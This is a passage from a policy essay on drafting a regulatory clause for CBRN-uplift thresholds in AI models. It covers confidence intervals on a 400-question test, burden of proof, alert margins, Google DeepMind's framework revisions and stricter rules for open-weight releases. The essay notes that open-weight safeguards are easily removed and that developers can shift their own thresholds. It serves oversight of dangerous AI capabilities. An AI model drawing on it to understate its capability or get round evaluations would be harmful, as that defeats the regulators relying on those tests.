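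The policymaker must also decide whether the limit covers one kind of weapon or all four. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards in a rocket launch, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If a government set a separate limit for each CBRN domain without checking the sum, it could accept four times the risk it intended.

Someone with access to intelligence should describe the actor. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, but governments know more about who might attempt an attack and with what resources. Anthropic's 2025 threshold is a good template for this part of the clause because it specified an attacker with funding and up to one year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which could cover very different people. Outside testers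 found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users but gave less trained users little help and sometimes made things worse for them. Whether a model like it crosses the threshold could therefore depend on which actor is chosen.

Before anyone tests a model, scientists should choose the task and decide what counts as a correct answer. If they use a harmless task in place of a dangerous one, they should also state how closely the two resemble each other. When experts have to estimate the chance that a whole attack would succeed, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage to a different assessor. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily adjust an estimate to produce a convenient total.

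The clause includes the baseline, even though a question set has no comparison group, because scientists need it to choose the cut-off. The cut-off should be near the score at which a model starts to help novices more than the internet does. A developer also needs the baseline if it runs a human study to rebut the presumption. One well-designed comparison is enough in that study, since Amazon's two-part rule would make uplift harder to find and so make the presumption too easy to rebut.

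The part on elicitation specifies a variant that doesn't refuse, which avoids the need for a refusal adjustment.

The regulator needs to be able to overrule a result in either direction because a test can understate or overstate a model's capability. Claude Mythos 5 scored below Anthropic's notable level on one virology task, apparently for a trivial reason, the length of its answers. A regulator that saw this could apply the safeguards anyway. It could also clear a model that scored high because its training data contained the questions. If the regulator published its reasons, outsiders could see whether the exceptions always favoured the same side.

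### A score of 78% against a cut-off of 80%

Suppose a model answers 312 of the 400 questions correctly, a score of 78%. If the clause said only that the score must be below 80%, the developer could release the model without the listed safeguards.

But the model might do better or worse on another 400 questions of the same kind. The standard error is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 400) = 0.0207, or 2.07 percentage points

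The clause requires 95% confidence that the score on all such questions is below 80%. Only the upper side matters, so the margin is 1.645 standard errors:

1.645 × 2.07 = 3.4 points, and 78% + 3.4 points = 81.4%

The upper limit is above 80%, so the developer has not shown what the clause requires. With 400 questions, the developer could show it only if the model got no more than 306 right, or 76.5%. A score of 78% would be low enough if the test had about 1,160 questions, because the margin would shrink to just under two points.

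The regulator could instead bear the burden of proof. It would then have to show with 95% confidence that the score was above 80%, and the developer would avoid the safeguards with any score up to about 83%. The next table gives the chance that a model clears the test under each rule. A model's "true score" is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

| True score | Measured score must be below 80% | Developer must show it is below 80% | Regulator must show it is above 80% |
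|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99% | 77% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 48% | 5% | 94% |
| 82% | 13% | 0.3% | 72% |
| 85% | 0.2% | nearly 0% | 15% |

If the regulator has the burden of proof, a model with a true score of 82% will probably be cleared even though it is over the threshold. If the developer has it, about a quarter of models with a true score of 75% will be subject to unnecessary safeguards. A policymaker who thinks that missing a dangerous model is much worse than restricting a harmless one should put the burden on the developer.

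The choice of confidence level reflects the same preference. At 80% confidence, the margin would be 1.7 points instead of 3.4, so the upper limit would be 79.7% and the model would clear the test. A statistician can calculate what each level implies, but the policymaker should choose the level.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Some tests include several questions about one laboratory procedure, and a single error about the procedure may lead a model to get them all wrong. In the extreme case, where questions come in groups of three and the model always gets a whole group right or wrong, 400 questions provide only as much information as 133 independent ones. The upper limit would then be 83.9%. The clause should require the tester to account for such groups. Otherwise, a developer could narrow the margin by adding near-duplicate questions.

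### Safety margins

The confidence limit accounts only for error from the choice of questions. Users may find better ways to get answers from the model after release, and the developer's next version may be more capable. A safety margin allows for both possibilities by setting an alert below the threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around such margins. Its thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For CBRN weapons, a model reaches this level if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The company runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to this level. It sets an alert threshold meant to catch a model that might reach the critical level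 before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company analyses it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually includes safeguards.

The drafted clause could have its own alert. The best score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose 14 points in seventeen months, or about five points every six months. If models improve at that rate on the 400 questions and the next test is six months away, the alert should be at about 75%. The model that scored 78% would have triggered it.

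An alert should lead to a review. If the developer instead had to show with 95% confidence that a model was below 75% before releasing it, the highest acceptable score would be about 71%. A model with a true score of 74% would then pass only about one time in eight, although it is six points below the 80% threshold. Each precaution is reasonable by itself, but combining them may produce a much stricter rule than the policymaker intended.

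Google DeepMind's margin affected how it treated Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reached the CBRN alert threshold in 2025. The company could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but later concluded that it had not. It says it applies safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has reached that level, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind revised its framework, and in November it reported that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold. The published scores gave no sign that the new model knew less biology. It did significantly better on LAB-Bench, with a notable gain over Deep Think on one part, and its score on the Virology Capabilities Test didn't change significantly. But Google DeepMind had changed its method to estimate the extra harm a model might cause, instead of looking mainly at capability. Google DeepMind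 says the new method is better calibrated to real-world harm, and it kept safeguards in place as a precaution. However, its CBRN results don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old alert threshold, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new method.

The April 2026 version gives the company more room to make such changes. Under the 2025 version, if a model set off an alert but proved to be far from the critical level, the company could respond by adding more capability tests. Now it may also move the alert threshold. This can be sensible, because an alert that every model sets off is useless, but a company that can move its own threshold will obviously be tempted to do so when an alert is inconvenient. A regulator could require the developer to publish the reason for any change, and to test the next model against both the old threshold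 and the new one.

The same version added a lower "tracked capability level" for CBRN attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". A model that reaches it needs an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case. This level partly serves the purpose of the intermediate warning levels proposed for Anthropic's thresholds. But neither definition gives a number of casualties, so it is hard to tell significant harm from severe harm. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

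### Why published weights need a separate clause

Most of the drafted clause works only if the developer can still add a filter or restrict access after a retest, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. RAND found in 2026 that several open-weight models were about as capable as leading closed ones. It also found that the open-weight models' built-in safeguards offered little lasting protection against misuse.

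This removes the middle option. A developer with a hosted model can respond to a worrying result with safeguards, but for open weights the choice is between publishing and withholding. The errors are also less evenly balanced. If a test wrongly stops a release, the developer can publish the weights later, after better tests. If it wrongly allows one, nobody can reverse it. So there is a stronger case for putting the burden of proof on the developer, and for a wider margin:

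| Part | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that count | Any that the tester has checked | None that users can remove |
| Cut-off | 80% | 70%, to allow for later improvements by users |
| Highest score that clears the test out of 400 | 76.5% | 66% |
| If the model does not clear it | Listed safeguards, or a human study | No publication until a human study shows that uplift is below the limit |
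| Use of a retest | Can change the safeguards | Can only inform decisions about later models |

The ten-point margin is a guess. Testers could improve on it by measuring how much better older open-weight models perform with current tools than they did at release.

Such a clause could delay the release of open weights by most of a year while a human study is done. Researchers use open weights to study how models work, and hospitals or small companies can run them without sending data to a supplier. Meanwhile, a developer could offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and still withdraw access. This monitoring might reveal a danger that the tests had missed, though six months without a serious incident would not prove that publishing the weights was safe.

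Google DeepMind's framework shows how an exception can weaken a rule of this kind. The company recommends strong protection against theft for any model at the critical CBRN level, because anyone with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. But it may accept less security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights "outweigh the risks". The company would make this judgement itself, and it doesn't say how it would measure the benefits or the risks.

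The framework also lets the company consider what rival models already offer. This is reasonable when an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public. But Koessler and colleagues point out that if developers may also consider the models they expect from competitors, each can justify a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless too.

An exception could avoid this by counting only models whose weights are already public. The developer would have to show that its model scored no higher than one of these on the same test, under the same conditions. The regulator would also need to name the comparison model and keep it fixed. Otherwise each new model could be better than the last by a difference too small for 400 questions to detect, and the added risk could accumulate.
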